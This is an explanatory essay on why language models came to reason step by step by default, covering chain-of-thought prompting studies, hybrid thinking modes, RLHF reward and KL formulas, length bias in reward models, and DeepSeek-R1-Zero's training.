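If models already reason by default, telling them to reason should matter less and less. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested this with three small 2024 models on the roughly 1,300 test problems of GSM8K. Mathstral is a model for mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5 is a general model that scores well on maths, and Llama 3.1 is a general model with no particular focus on reasoning. They gave each model the problem alone, the problem with "Let's think step by step" as the start of the response, or the problem after up to 16 solved examples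 from the GSM8K training set.

| | Problem alone | "Let's think step by step" | Solved examples (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Mathstral scored almost ten points lower with solved examples, the original method for getting models to reason, than with no help. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples distract the model by making it imitate somebody else's style while it solves the problem. In support of this, Mathstral did much better when the examples were solutions it had written itself (up to 83.6%). The evidence that examples hurt is weaker for Qwen2.5. According to the article's text, it never scored above 83.4% with examples, but the results table includes a score of 87.6%, only one point below its score with the problem alone.

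Examples appear to lower scores partly because of how answers are formatted. With one example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% under a scoring rule that looked for the answer after a particular symbol, because 96.5% of its responses had no valid answer in that format. The same solutions scored 86.9% when the researchers prompted the model to state its final answer as a number.

The simple request still raised the scores of all three models, by 2.3 points for each of the two that were good at maths and by 14 for Llama 3.1. Llama's gain seems to conflict with the claim that it reasons by default. Pushkin and colleagues give an example that may explain it. Somebody has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and pours the rest into 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. How much water is in the mixture? The nine remaining litres of orange drink contain 6 litres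 of water and the pineapple drink contains 9, so the answer is 15. Mathstral worked through the steps in order. Llama answered "16 liters" before explaining. In its explanation it reached 15, subtracted the spilled litre a second time, and eventually returned to 16.

Llama wrote plenty of steps here, but they came after the answer and could not influence it. A response can therefore look like reasoning without containing a chain of thought that helps produce the answer. Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to show the contrast, and they say that Llama also produced good step-by-step solutions to other problems. Their study covers only three small, older models and one set of school maths problems, so it shows a trend among 2024 chat models, not how 2026 models respond to prompts.

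### When reasoning became a setting

Reasoning models complicate this question because they write their chain of thought in a separate thinking block before the answer. Chat apps often hide the block or show only a summary, so a user may see a short, direct answer even though the model wrote thousands of words of reasoning first.

Many developers now sell hybrid models, which can either think first or answer straight away. The same weights serve both modes (Liu and Honavar, 2026, *Thinking Leakage*). OpenAI and Anthropic also offer several levels of reasoning effort between the two.

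Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose weights are public, have such a switch, which Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. In thinking mode, the input ends where the response should begin, and the model itself writes the marker that opens a thinking block. In no-thinking mode, the software adds an empty thinking block to the input, with both the opening and closing markers, and the model continues as if it had finished thinking.

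Qwen3 reasons unprompted in a fairly strict sense, since it takes extra text to prevent a chain of thought. In 2022, by contrast, researchers added text to make GPT-3 reason.

Other companies chose a different default. According to TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), Anthropic's Opus 4.5 answers quickly unless someone switches on its "extended thinking" mode, as Claude models have done since Sonnet 3.7. Switching on that mode is a request for reasoning, even if the question itself doesn't ask for it. Whether Opus 4.5 reasons by default therefore depends as much on the product's settings as on the model.

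### Models that choose when to think

A model that reasons step by step by default will spend hundreds of words on 1 + 1, but with reasoning off by default it will fail at hard problems unless the user changes the setting. Several developers have therefore trained models to choose when to reason.

Lou, Sun and colleagues at ByteDance published one of the more detailed accounts of how to do this. In *AdaCoT* (Lou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), another language model first sorted the training questions into those that probably needed a chain of thought and those that didn't. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the main model to fill the thinking block for the first group and leave it empty for the second. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the reward for each response was

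R = R_base − α₁·P_miss − α₂·P_over − γ·P_format.

R_base measures the quality of the response. P_miss is 1 if the model skipped reasoning on a question that needed it, P_over is 1 if it reasoned when it didn't need to, and P_format is 1 if it got the format wrong. Each is otherwise 0. The weights α₁, α₂ and γ set the penalty for each fault, so the developers can change α₁ and α₂ to make the model more or less inclined to think.

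The first token after the marker that opens the thinking block determines whether the model reasons. If that token closes the block, the model answers immediately. Lou and colleagues found that further training can easily make the model worse at this choice. After a round of reinforcement learning on maths alone, where thinking almost always helps, the model reasoned about practically everything and made the right choice on only 50.6% of 1,000 everyday prompts. When they excluded that token from the maths training, so that the training could no longer change the choice directly, the model chose correctly on 81.3% of the prompts.

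On 15 public benchmarks, a version that never used a chain of thought averaged 47.7% and one that always did averaged 65.0%. The adaptive versions fell in between. One reasoned on 53.3% of the questions and scored 62.8%, and another reasoned on 67.7% and scored 64.4%. On ordinary user traffic, Lou and colleagues reduced the share of responses with reasoning to 3.18%. Benchmarks contain many difficult maths and programming questions, so a model can reason on most of them but rarely do so in everyday use.

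Anthropic brought a similar feature to Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that developers using earlier Opus models had to set a fixed token budget for extended thinking. With "adaptive thinking", the model determines whether to reason about a prompt and for how long. It can also reason between the steps of a longer task, such as after receiving a search result. Developers can still adjust how readily it thinks by choosing one of four effort levels, from low to max.

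Whether models like these reason without being asked depends on the question, the effort level, and how heavily the developer penalised unnecessary thinking during training.

### Reasoning that returns when thinking is off

Developers and researchers have several ways to stop a reasoning model from thinking. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes two of them: an empty thinking block, as in Qwen3, and a block that contains only a statement that the thinking is finished. The survey also cites research in which models sometimes reasoned anyway. Some started reasoning again and then closed the thinking block a second time, and others reasoned in the answer without any marker.

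*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning in no-thinking mode. The models answered competition maths, other maths problems and graduate-level science questions, and another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged whether the visible answers contained reasoning. It found reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases. Qwen3-8B also wrote more than Qwen2.5-7B, an older chat model without a thinking mode. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, Qwen3-8B's responses averaged 4,062 tokens, compared with 1,729 for Qwen2.5-7B, and it got 24% of the problems right, compared with 6.7%.

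These figures need care for two reasons. The example question that Wang and colleagues print begins with "Please reason step by step". If the other questions did too, Qwen3 had two conflicting instructions and followed the more explicit one, so its reasoning was prompted. The older model is also a doubtful example of one that doesn't reason. Wang and colleagues describe it that way because it never wrote words such as "wait" or "hmm", which models often use when they revise their work. But 1,729 tokens is far more than a model needs to state a number, so it presumably wrote out steps as well, without reconsidering them.

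Their training experiment is more convincing because it starts both models from the same base. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B only on answers without thinking, and another on a mixture of answers with and without it. They tested both in no-thinking mode on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. The first copy averaged 430 tokens per answer, never wrote "wait" or similar words, and got 53.1% right. The second averaged 2,971 tokens, wrote such words more than 64,000 times, and got 77.4% right. Including answers with thinking in the training had clearly changed how the model answered in no-thinking mode.

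Wang and colleagues reduced this leak by training on more examples answered without thinking, using different questions for the examples with and without thinking, and teaching the model to reason before teaching it to switch modes. Their recipe cut the average answer on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens under standard hybrid training to 585, without reducing accuracy in either mode.

Further training can make more reasoning leak into the visible answer. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning in no-thinking mode, rewarding them for correct final answers to maths problems. On 90 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in that mode rose from 17% to 43%, compared with 74% in thinking mode. Its answers also grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and the average number of words and phrases like "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer. The thinking block was still empty, but the model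 had begun to do part of its usual reasoning in the visible answer, so the higher accuracy isn't evidence of better intuition.

Zhu and colleagues then exaggerated the effect of the training by multiplying the change it had made to the original model's weights by a factor greater than 1. When they tripled the change, 51% of the responses contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although the software had already closed the block before the response began. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 responses in no-thinking mode. The marker appeared near the end of the response, almost exactly where it appears in thinking mode. The best of these exaggerated models got 72% of the problems right, just below the 74% scored in thinking mode. This is what one would expect if training mostly brought back an existing ability.

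Liu and Honavar estimated how much of such gains comes from returning thinking. They looked at the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, and averaged them separately over text from the two modes of the original model. The difference between the averages is a vector v that points from no-thinking to thinking. They could then push the model towards thinking while it wrote in no-thinking mode, by changing the activations h at every token:

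h → h + α·v.

With α = 1, the push is as large as the average difference between the modes. Without any training, the best pushes achieved 92% to 110% of the accuracy gain from each model's best trained version.

They also did the reverse, measuring how far training had moved a model along v and subtracting that amount while the model wrote. In the nine trained models that had improved and moved towards thinking, 42% to 79% of the gain depended on this movement. Pushing in a random direction had almost no effect, so the drop in score was probably not just damage from the intervention. Both studies used small models and competition maths, but both found that a higher score with thinking off can come largely from reasoning that has moved into the answer.

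Models can also write out their reasoning in tool calls. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, the institute behind the very difficult maths benchmark FrontierMath, reported in a tweet that Claude Opus 4.5 did almost as well on the benchmark with thinking switched off. The model could run calculations in Python, but according to Burnham, it instead wrote a series of programs that consisted mostly of long comments, which the computer ignores, and printed something trivial. The model could read these comments back, so they worked as a chain of thought. Burnham described only one model on one benchmark and gave no count of how often this happened. But his report means that an empty thinking block and a short final answer are not enough to show that a model answered without written steps, and that researchers also have to read what it wrote into its tools.

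## What was different about the way ChatGPT was trained?

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to train its InstructGPT models. OpenAI had also already used RLHF on text-davinci-003, which gave the intuitive wrong answer to 80% of the CRT puzzles, so what changed between that model and ChatGPT must be more specific than the use of RLHF. In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with "slight differences in the data collection setup".

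### From rankings to a score

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to varied prompts. The contractors had written most of these prompts themselves, and the rest came from people who had used OpenAI's earlier models. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts.

In the next step, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which makes six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The researchers used the pairs to train the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. For a pair in which the contractor preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

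loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Here x is the prompt, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Scoring one point higher than another answer implies a 73% chance that a contractor will prefer the higher-scoring one, and scoring two points higher implies an 88% chance. The researchers averaged this loss over all the pairs from a ranking.

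The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a separate check, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the contractors whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The models therefore predicted a contractor's choice almost as well as another contractor would have.

This loss does not depend on whether an answer is correct. A wrong answer gets a high score if contractors tend to like answers of that kind, and OpenAI acknowledged in the ChatGPT post that its reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". The InstructGPT prompts also gave the reward model little training in maths. Ouyang and colleagues report that 45.6% of the prompts asked for a piece of text such as a short story, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for ideas, and their breakdown has no separate category for maths.

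### From the score to a new model

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes a complete answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step used about 31,000 prompts and needed no new human judgments.

A model that only chased high scores could end up writing strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues therefore penalised it for moving away from the model they had started with. Their objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is the average over prompts and answers of

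r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, the one after supervised fine-tuning, gives the same answer. The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of moving away. (In the main InstructGPT models, the researchers added a term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Without that term, the objective has a simple solution.)

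To find the solution, define a new set of probabilities:

π_opt(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, scales the results so that they add up to 1. For a single prompt, the objective can then be rearranged into

β·log Z(x) − β·(divergence of π from π_opt).

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The second is never positive, and it is zero only if π equals π_opt. The best possible model therefore gives each answer the probability π_opt.

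A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the starting model gives a certain kind of answer 5% of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.2 points higher than the alternatives, which means contractors would prefer it in only 55% of comparisons. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a study of training with human preferences, used β = 0.05 for most of its PPO runs. At the optimum, that value multiplies the answer's probability relative to the others by e⁴, or about 55, and raises its share from 5% to 74%. With β = 0.0325, which the study used with larger reward models, the share rises to 96%. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, but a slight preference among raters can still make the model strongly favor one kind of answer.

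The formula also implies that an answer the starting model would never give still has probability zero after training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly describes the method as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The method used less than 2% of the computation and data of base training, so it had limited scope for teaching new abilities. Even so, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

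### Which models had reinforcement learning?

When OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for developers in January 2022, it mentioned in a footnote to the announcement that these models came from a "similar but slightly different training method". Many people still assumed that they were the RLHF models from the paper. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post, the writer admits discussing text-davinci-002's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" for months with dozens of people, none of whom objected.

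According to OpenAI's model index for researchers, a web page it later took down, the company trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that raters had given the top score of 7 out of 7. Only text-davinci-003 had been through reinforcement learning against a reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* draws the same distinction.

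The methods are not entirely separate, however. According to the forum discussion, InstructGPT researcher Jan Leike said the top-rated answers came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their behavior by imitating their answers.

| Model | Released | Starting model, in OpenAI's description | Training after that |
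|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 2020 | None (it is the base model) | None |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised, on written and top-rated answers |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | "an improvement on text-davinci-002" | RLHF |
| First ChatGPT | November 2022 | "a model in the GPT‑3.5 series" | Supervised, on dialogues and InstructGPT data, then RLHF |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | "an improvement on text-davinci-003" | "optimized for chat" |
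| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A new base model | RLHF, few details |

Hagendorff and colleagues write that OpenAI had used RLHF since text-davinci-002, but the index contradicts this. The correction slightly strengthens the case that RLHF alone was not enough to produce deliberate-looking answers. Of the three versions of davinci in their study, only the last had been trained with reinforcement learning, yet all three gave the intuitive wrong answer to between 70% and 90% of the CRT puzzles.

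The names are also misleading. Hagendorff and colleagues call text-davinci-003 a GPT-3 model, as Scale AI does, but OpenAI's index puts it in the GPT-3.5 series, together with code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The jump from intuitive errors to correct answers therefore happened within the GPT-3.5 series. *GPT-3.5*, a wiki page that links to the index, preserves OpenAI's definition of the series as models "trained on a blend of text and code from before Q4 2021". By that definition, text-davinci-003 was also trained on code, so training on code is unlikely to have been enough to produce the jump.

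### Did ChatGPT come from text-davinci-003?

According to Hagendorff and colleagues, OpenAI says it made gpt-3.5-turbo by fine-tuning text-davinci-003 for chat. If so, the two models would share almost all their training except that last step. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) gives the same account. AIwire (2022), a trade publication, also reported a few days after the launch that ChatGPT was based on text-davinci-003.

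OpenAI's own wording is weaker. In its index, OpenAI describes text-davinci-002 as "based on" code-davinci-002, but calls gpt-3.5-turbo "an improvement on" text-davinci-003. An improvement could be the same network with further training or a separately trained replacement.

The launch post fits the second reading somewhat better. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "sibling model to InstructGPT" and said it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, "which finished training in early 2022". It did not release text-davinci-003 until 28 November, two days before ChatGPT. OpenAI could have held back a finished text-davinci-003 for most of a year, but code-davinci-002 fits the description better. In a history of these models, Yao Fu also traces text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT to code-davinci-002.

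The dates of the training data are also weak evidence that gpt-3.5-turbo was more than text-davinci-003 adapted for chat. *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023), a blog post that copies OpenAI's list of models, gives June 2021 as the end of the data for text-davinci-003 and September 2021 for versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page also gives September 2021. A model that had only been adapted for chat would normally keep the earlier date. However, the newer text could have come from later training, or OpenAI may have recorded the dates loosely.

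The two models may also not be the same size, since OpenAI charged less for gpt-3.5-turbo than for text-davinci-003. The lower price could mean a smaller network or just a cheaper way of running one. In either case, the better answers would not be due to a larger model.

ChatGPT may therefore have been trained directly from text-davinci-003, but this is unproven. If it was, the later training improved its answers. If both came from an older model, their starting points may also have differed, so comparing them is weaker evidence of what the chat training alone did.

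### What could still explain the difference?

RLHF alone was not enough on either family tree, because text-davinci-003 had RLHF and still failed. But RLHF may still have played a part, because its result depends on the starting model π₀, the scores r, and how far training moves the model, which β helps to determine. All of these can differ between two models trained with RLHF. OpenAI also warned in its index that models trained by the same method might have had different data.

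The best-documented change was to the starting model. Human trainers wrote example conversations for ChatGPT with help from a model's suggestions, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues. If the trainers answered maths questions with worked solutions, supervised fine-tuning alone could have taught ChatGPT to write out steps. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on arithmetic problems with reasoning. That would also be a change to the starting model, as would any other fine-tuning that OpenAI didn't mention.

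The scores may have changed because OpenAI collected new rankings, this time of replies in conversations. OpenAI partly blamed ChatGPT's wordiness on trainers who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". The same preference could have favoured written-out reasoning, since a worked solution is longer than a bare number. But OpenAI didn't say whether the raters for text-davinci-003 shared this preference, so it is unclear whether it was new.

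ChatGPT may also have had more reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported "several iterations" of ranking answers, training reward models and fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues had also described repeating these steps, but most of their rankings compared answers from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI published no comparable account of text-davinci-003, so outsiders can't tell whether it or ChatGPT went through more rounds.

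A more direct hint about the semantic illusions is that OpenAI knew, before it built ChatGPT, that InstructGPT had trouble with false premises. It may well have trained ChatGPT against this weakness. Ouyang and colleagues listed it among InstructGPT's remaining problems, and reported that the model offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The ChatGPT post says that ChatGPT can "challenge incorrect premises" and compares the two models on a request to describe Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506 and then answered as if he had arrived in 2015. OpenAI picked this example itself, so it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would object.

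OpenAI disclosed more about maths training for GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company added problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems, to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. Both sets come with worked solutions. The added text was a tiny fraction of the total, and the disclosure covers only GPT-4, so it can't explain the first ChatGPT's answers. But it shows that OpenAI was deliberately training a model on worked maths within months of ChatGPT's launch.

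The same report left out GPT-4's size, the makeup of its training data and details of its training method. For the first ChatGPT, OpenAI never published the trainers' conversations, their instructions, the value of β or the share of prompts that involved maths. It also never said whether the training text included puzzles like the bat and the ball.

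## How could training make a model reason by default?

OpenAI published little about ChatGPT's training, so the best evidence on where a reasoning habit can come from is in other models, whose training researchers can inspect or repeat. Three plausible causes are imitation, preference, and usefulness. A model can imitate example answers that show their working. Raters may prefer long, well-explained answers whether or not the explanation helps, and training on their ratings would then encourage such answers. Reasoning steps also make correct answers more likely, so training that rewards correct answers encourages those steps even if nobody cares about the style.

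These causes should produce different patterns. Imitation should produce steps on the kinds of question where the examples had them. Preference should produce explanations almost everywhere, including after the model has already answered. Usefulness should produce steps before the answer, mostly where they raise accuracy.

### Examples that show their working

If the example answers to maths questions in supervised fine-tuning begin by setting up an equation, the model learns to begin the same way, even when the user asks only for the result. This training does not measure whether the steps help.

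This method was available just before ChatGPT. In 2022, Chung and colleagues at Google published Flan, a fine-tuning method that used a large mixture of tasks and included many answers with worked steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) compared base models with versions fine-tuned on instructions, giving both only the question. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-2 Large scored 34.8% as a base model and 67.8% after fine-tuning. The much smaller Mistral 7B went from 9.9% to 31.2%. Fine-tuning changes more than whether a model writes out steps, so imitation may not explain the whole gain. The fine-tuned models still answered some questions straight away, despite the worked examples in their training.

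Imitation can also determine how thoughtful a model sounds. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek prepared a few thousand examples for its reasoning model of that name. People rewrote some of an earlier model's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest using those samples as a guide, and people checked the results. The earlier model tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while DeepSeek-R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek made this change because, it said, users find first-person reasoning more engaging. It also warned that the style mostly reflects the company's own engineering and isn't a sign of human-like intelligence.

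### Raters who like long answers

OpenAI partly blamed ChatGPT's wordiness on trainers who preferred longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much such a preference can matter. They trained small Llama models with RLHF on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on a technical forum, and RLCD contains preferences a language model generated for conversations.

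| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate the effect of length from everything else, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length and checked how much the reward model's scores had risen within each group. On WebGPT they had hardly risen, so the model's higher scores came almost entirely from writing longer answers. This comparison is shaky because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones. But in a second run that kept the model closer to its starting point, gains within the groups still accounted for only 15% of the improvement.

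They then removed the reward model and rewarded nothing but length, with the score

1 − |length / L − 1|,

which is highest when an answer reaches the target length L. Other language models, standing in for human judges, liked the results about as much as those of normal RLHF. The judges may well have favoured long answers themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers simply took the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, the answers were longer than those from length-only training (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model made the difference. It discourages padding and repetition, so the model has to become longer by being more descriptive. On a maths problem, the most natural way to write a longer answer is probably to show the working.

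In the WebGPT data, people preferred longer answers only slightly, choosing them 55.7% of the time. But among answers to the same question, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72. The reward model exaggerated the raters' preference because length is easier to learn from noisy choices than quality is. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model then correctly predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, little better than chance.

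Later reward models have the same problem in a milder form. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47 for several reward models, including some trained to have no length bias. These correlations don't prove bias, because longer answers are sometimes better. But in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a reward model's scores had a 0.53 correlation with length even though its training data had no explicit preference for length, and the best remedy only lowered this to 0.47. The developers of the reasoning model *MiniMax-M1* (2025) found that tests before training often failed to prevent the problem, so they had to monitor length during training and recalibrate the reward model whenever answers grew longer for no good reason.

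*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that much of the length standard RLHF adds to answers is unnecessary. On a benchmark of chat requests, standard RLHF doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A corrected method raised the model's score on the same benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 while adding only seven tokens to the average answer.

None of these experiments counted chains of thought, and a longer answer need not contain one. A rater who likes explanations may be just as happy when the answer comes first and the justification follows, as with Llama's "16 liters" in the fruit juice problem. Rater preference can therefore explain why ChatGPT wrote more, but it doesn't by itself explain why the reasoning came before the answer.

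### When only the answer counts

A reward for correct answers can supply that help. Suppose a model answers maths questions in one of two styles. Direct answers are right 40% of the time and stepwise answers 80% of the time, but only 10% of answers are stepwise at first. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44.

Reinforcement learning compares each answer's reward with this average. The difference is called the advantage, and the training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A right answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.44 = +0.56 and a wrong one has −0.44, regardless of style. But the two styles are not right equally often, so their average advantages differ:

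stepwise: 0.8 × 0.56 − 0.2 × 0.44 = +0.36

direct: 0.4 × 0.56 − 0.6 × 0.44 = −0.04

The model will write steps more often, although nobody rewarded the style.

A cruder method shows more clearly how fast this can happen. Suppose the developers collect answers, discard the wrong ones and fine-tune the model on the rest. If 8 of 10 stepwise answers and 36 of 90 direct answers are right, stepwise answers make up 8 of the 44 that remain, or 18%. If the model copies that proportion, three more rounds raise the share to 31%, 47% and 64%. The ratio of stepwise to direct answers doubles each round because stepwise answers are right twice as often.

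The example depends on three assumptions. The first is that the model already writes steps now and then. If it did so once in 1,000 answers, it would take about ten rounds for half its answers to include steps, and if it never did, the training would have nothing to strengthen. The second is that steps help. The training would favor neither style on questions where steps make no difference, and it would discourage steps where they cause mistakes, as they seem to have done for ChatGPT on simple addition and subtraction. The third is that the two success rates stay fixed, whereas real training could make the direct answers more accurate too.

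### Steps that base models write but rarely choose

The first assumption seems to hold, at least for easy problems. Wang and Zhou looked for reasoning in base models without asking them to reason. They gave the model only a question and a format that indicated an answer should follow. They then took the ten most probable first tokens, forced the model to start with each in turn, and let it continue by choosing the most probable token at each step.

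In one GSM8K problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. PaLM-2 Large normally answered "$60.00". When its answer started with the tenth most probable first token instead, it began "We can calculate the price" and worked out that 16 glasses would cost $80 at full price and the discount on 8 of them is $16, so Kylar pays $64, which is correct. The model could solve the problem, but its most probable first token led to a guess.

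Wang and Zhou also found a way to pick out the good paths without knowing the right answer. For each token of the final answer, they took the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices, then averaged these gaps. The average gap was 0.994 for the $64 answer and 0.029 for "$60.00". In the first 100 problems of GSM8K, 88% of the paths with the largest average gap contained a chain of thought. Choosing answers this way raised accuracy on the full set from 34.8% to 63.2% for PaLM-2 Large, not far below its fine-tuned version, and from 9.9% to 25.1% for Mistral 7B.

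These results don't mean that base models reason by default. When Wang and Zhou used ordinary random sampling to get ten answers from PaLM-2 Large and took the most common one, accuracy rose only to 40.6%, because the model nearly always began with a direct answer. Correct hidden paths were also common only when a problem took one or two steps, and became hard to find from three onwards. On the coin-flip task, using these paths raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips but only from 48% to 55% with four. The models wrote out the flips but lost track of which side was up.

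This suggests that text-davinci-003 may have been able to produce stepwise answers to the trick puzzles it failed. The researchers saw only its most probable answers, and none of those contained steps. If stepwise answers were among its less probable ones, a modest change in training would have been enough to make them the most probable. Nobody has tested this on text-davinci-003 itself.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

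DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known test of whether a model will learn to reason because reasoning is useful. DeepSeek trained it from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base without supervised fine-tuning, so it had no example solutions to copy at this stage. The training used maths, programming and logic problems with answers that a computer could check.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. An answer earned one reward if it was correct and another if the reasoning was inside a thinking block. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for these problems because it had found that models learn to exploit such scores in long training runs. The advantage of each answer was

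(its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

This is the calculation from the two-style example with an extra division. If only correctness counts and 7 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.13 and each wrong one about −0.88.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In one answer it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." and went back over the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as behaviour the model developed by itself, since the rewards did not specify how to reason.

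The R1-Zero experiment shows that a reward for correct answers can turn short reasoning into long reasoning, but not that the same reward would make a model that answers directly start to reason. R1-Zero was already prompted to reason. Its input described an assistant that first thinks about the reasoning process and then answers, and an answer without a thinking block would have lost the format reward.

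The growth in length also had other causes. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, after step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another cause in the training algorithm, which divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length. Each token in a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 500 tokens. This favours longer answers when the model is wrong and shorter ones when it is right.

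When Liu and colleagues removed this division and trained a small model, its answers still grew longer while its reward was rising. Once progress slowed, though, they grew less than they had with the division, and wrong answers were much shorter. Answers therefore seem to get longer partly because the extra length is useful and partly because of an unintended effect of the formula. The researchers found the same flaw in all five open-source training programs they checked.

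### How much was already in the base model?

Liu and colleagues also tested how much of R1-Zero's behaviour existed before the reinforcement learning. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 competition maths questions, with the same instruction to think first that they gave R1-Zero. The base model already wrote things like "Aha! I can use this" and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero wrote such remarks more often, but its answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate than those without them.

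How often base models check themselves depends on the model and the input. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous self-reflection in only about 0.6% of a base model's answers on MATH500. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model partway through its base training corrected a wrong answer to a programming question after the researchers added "Wait,". This shows that the model could correct itself when cued, but not that it would do so unprompted. If self-checking is useful, even a 0.6% rate could be enough for training to begin reinforcing it.

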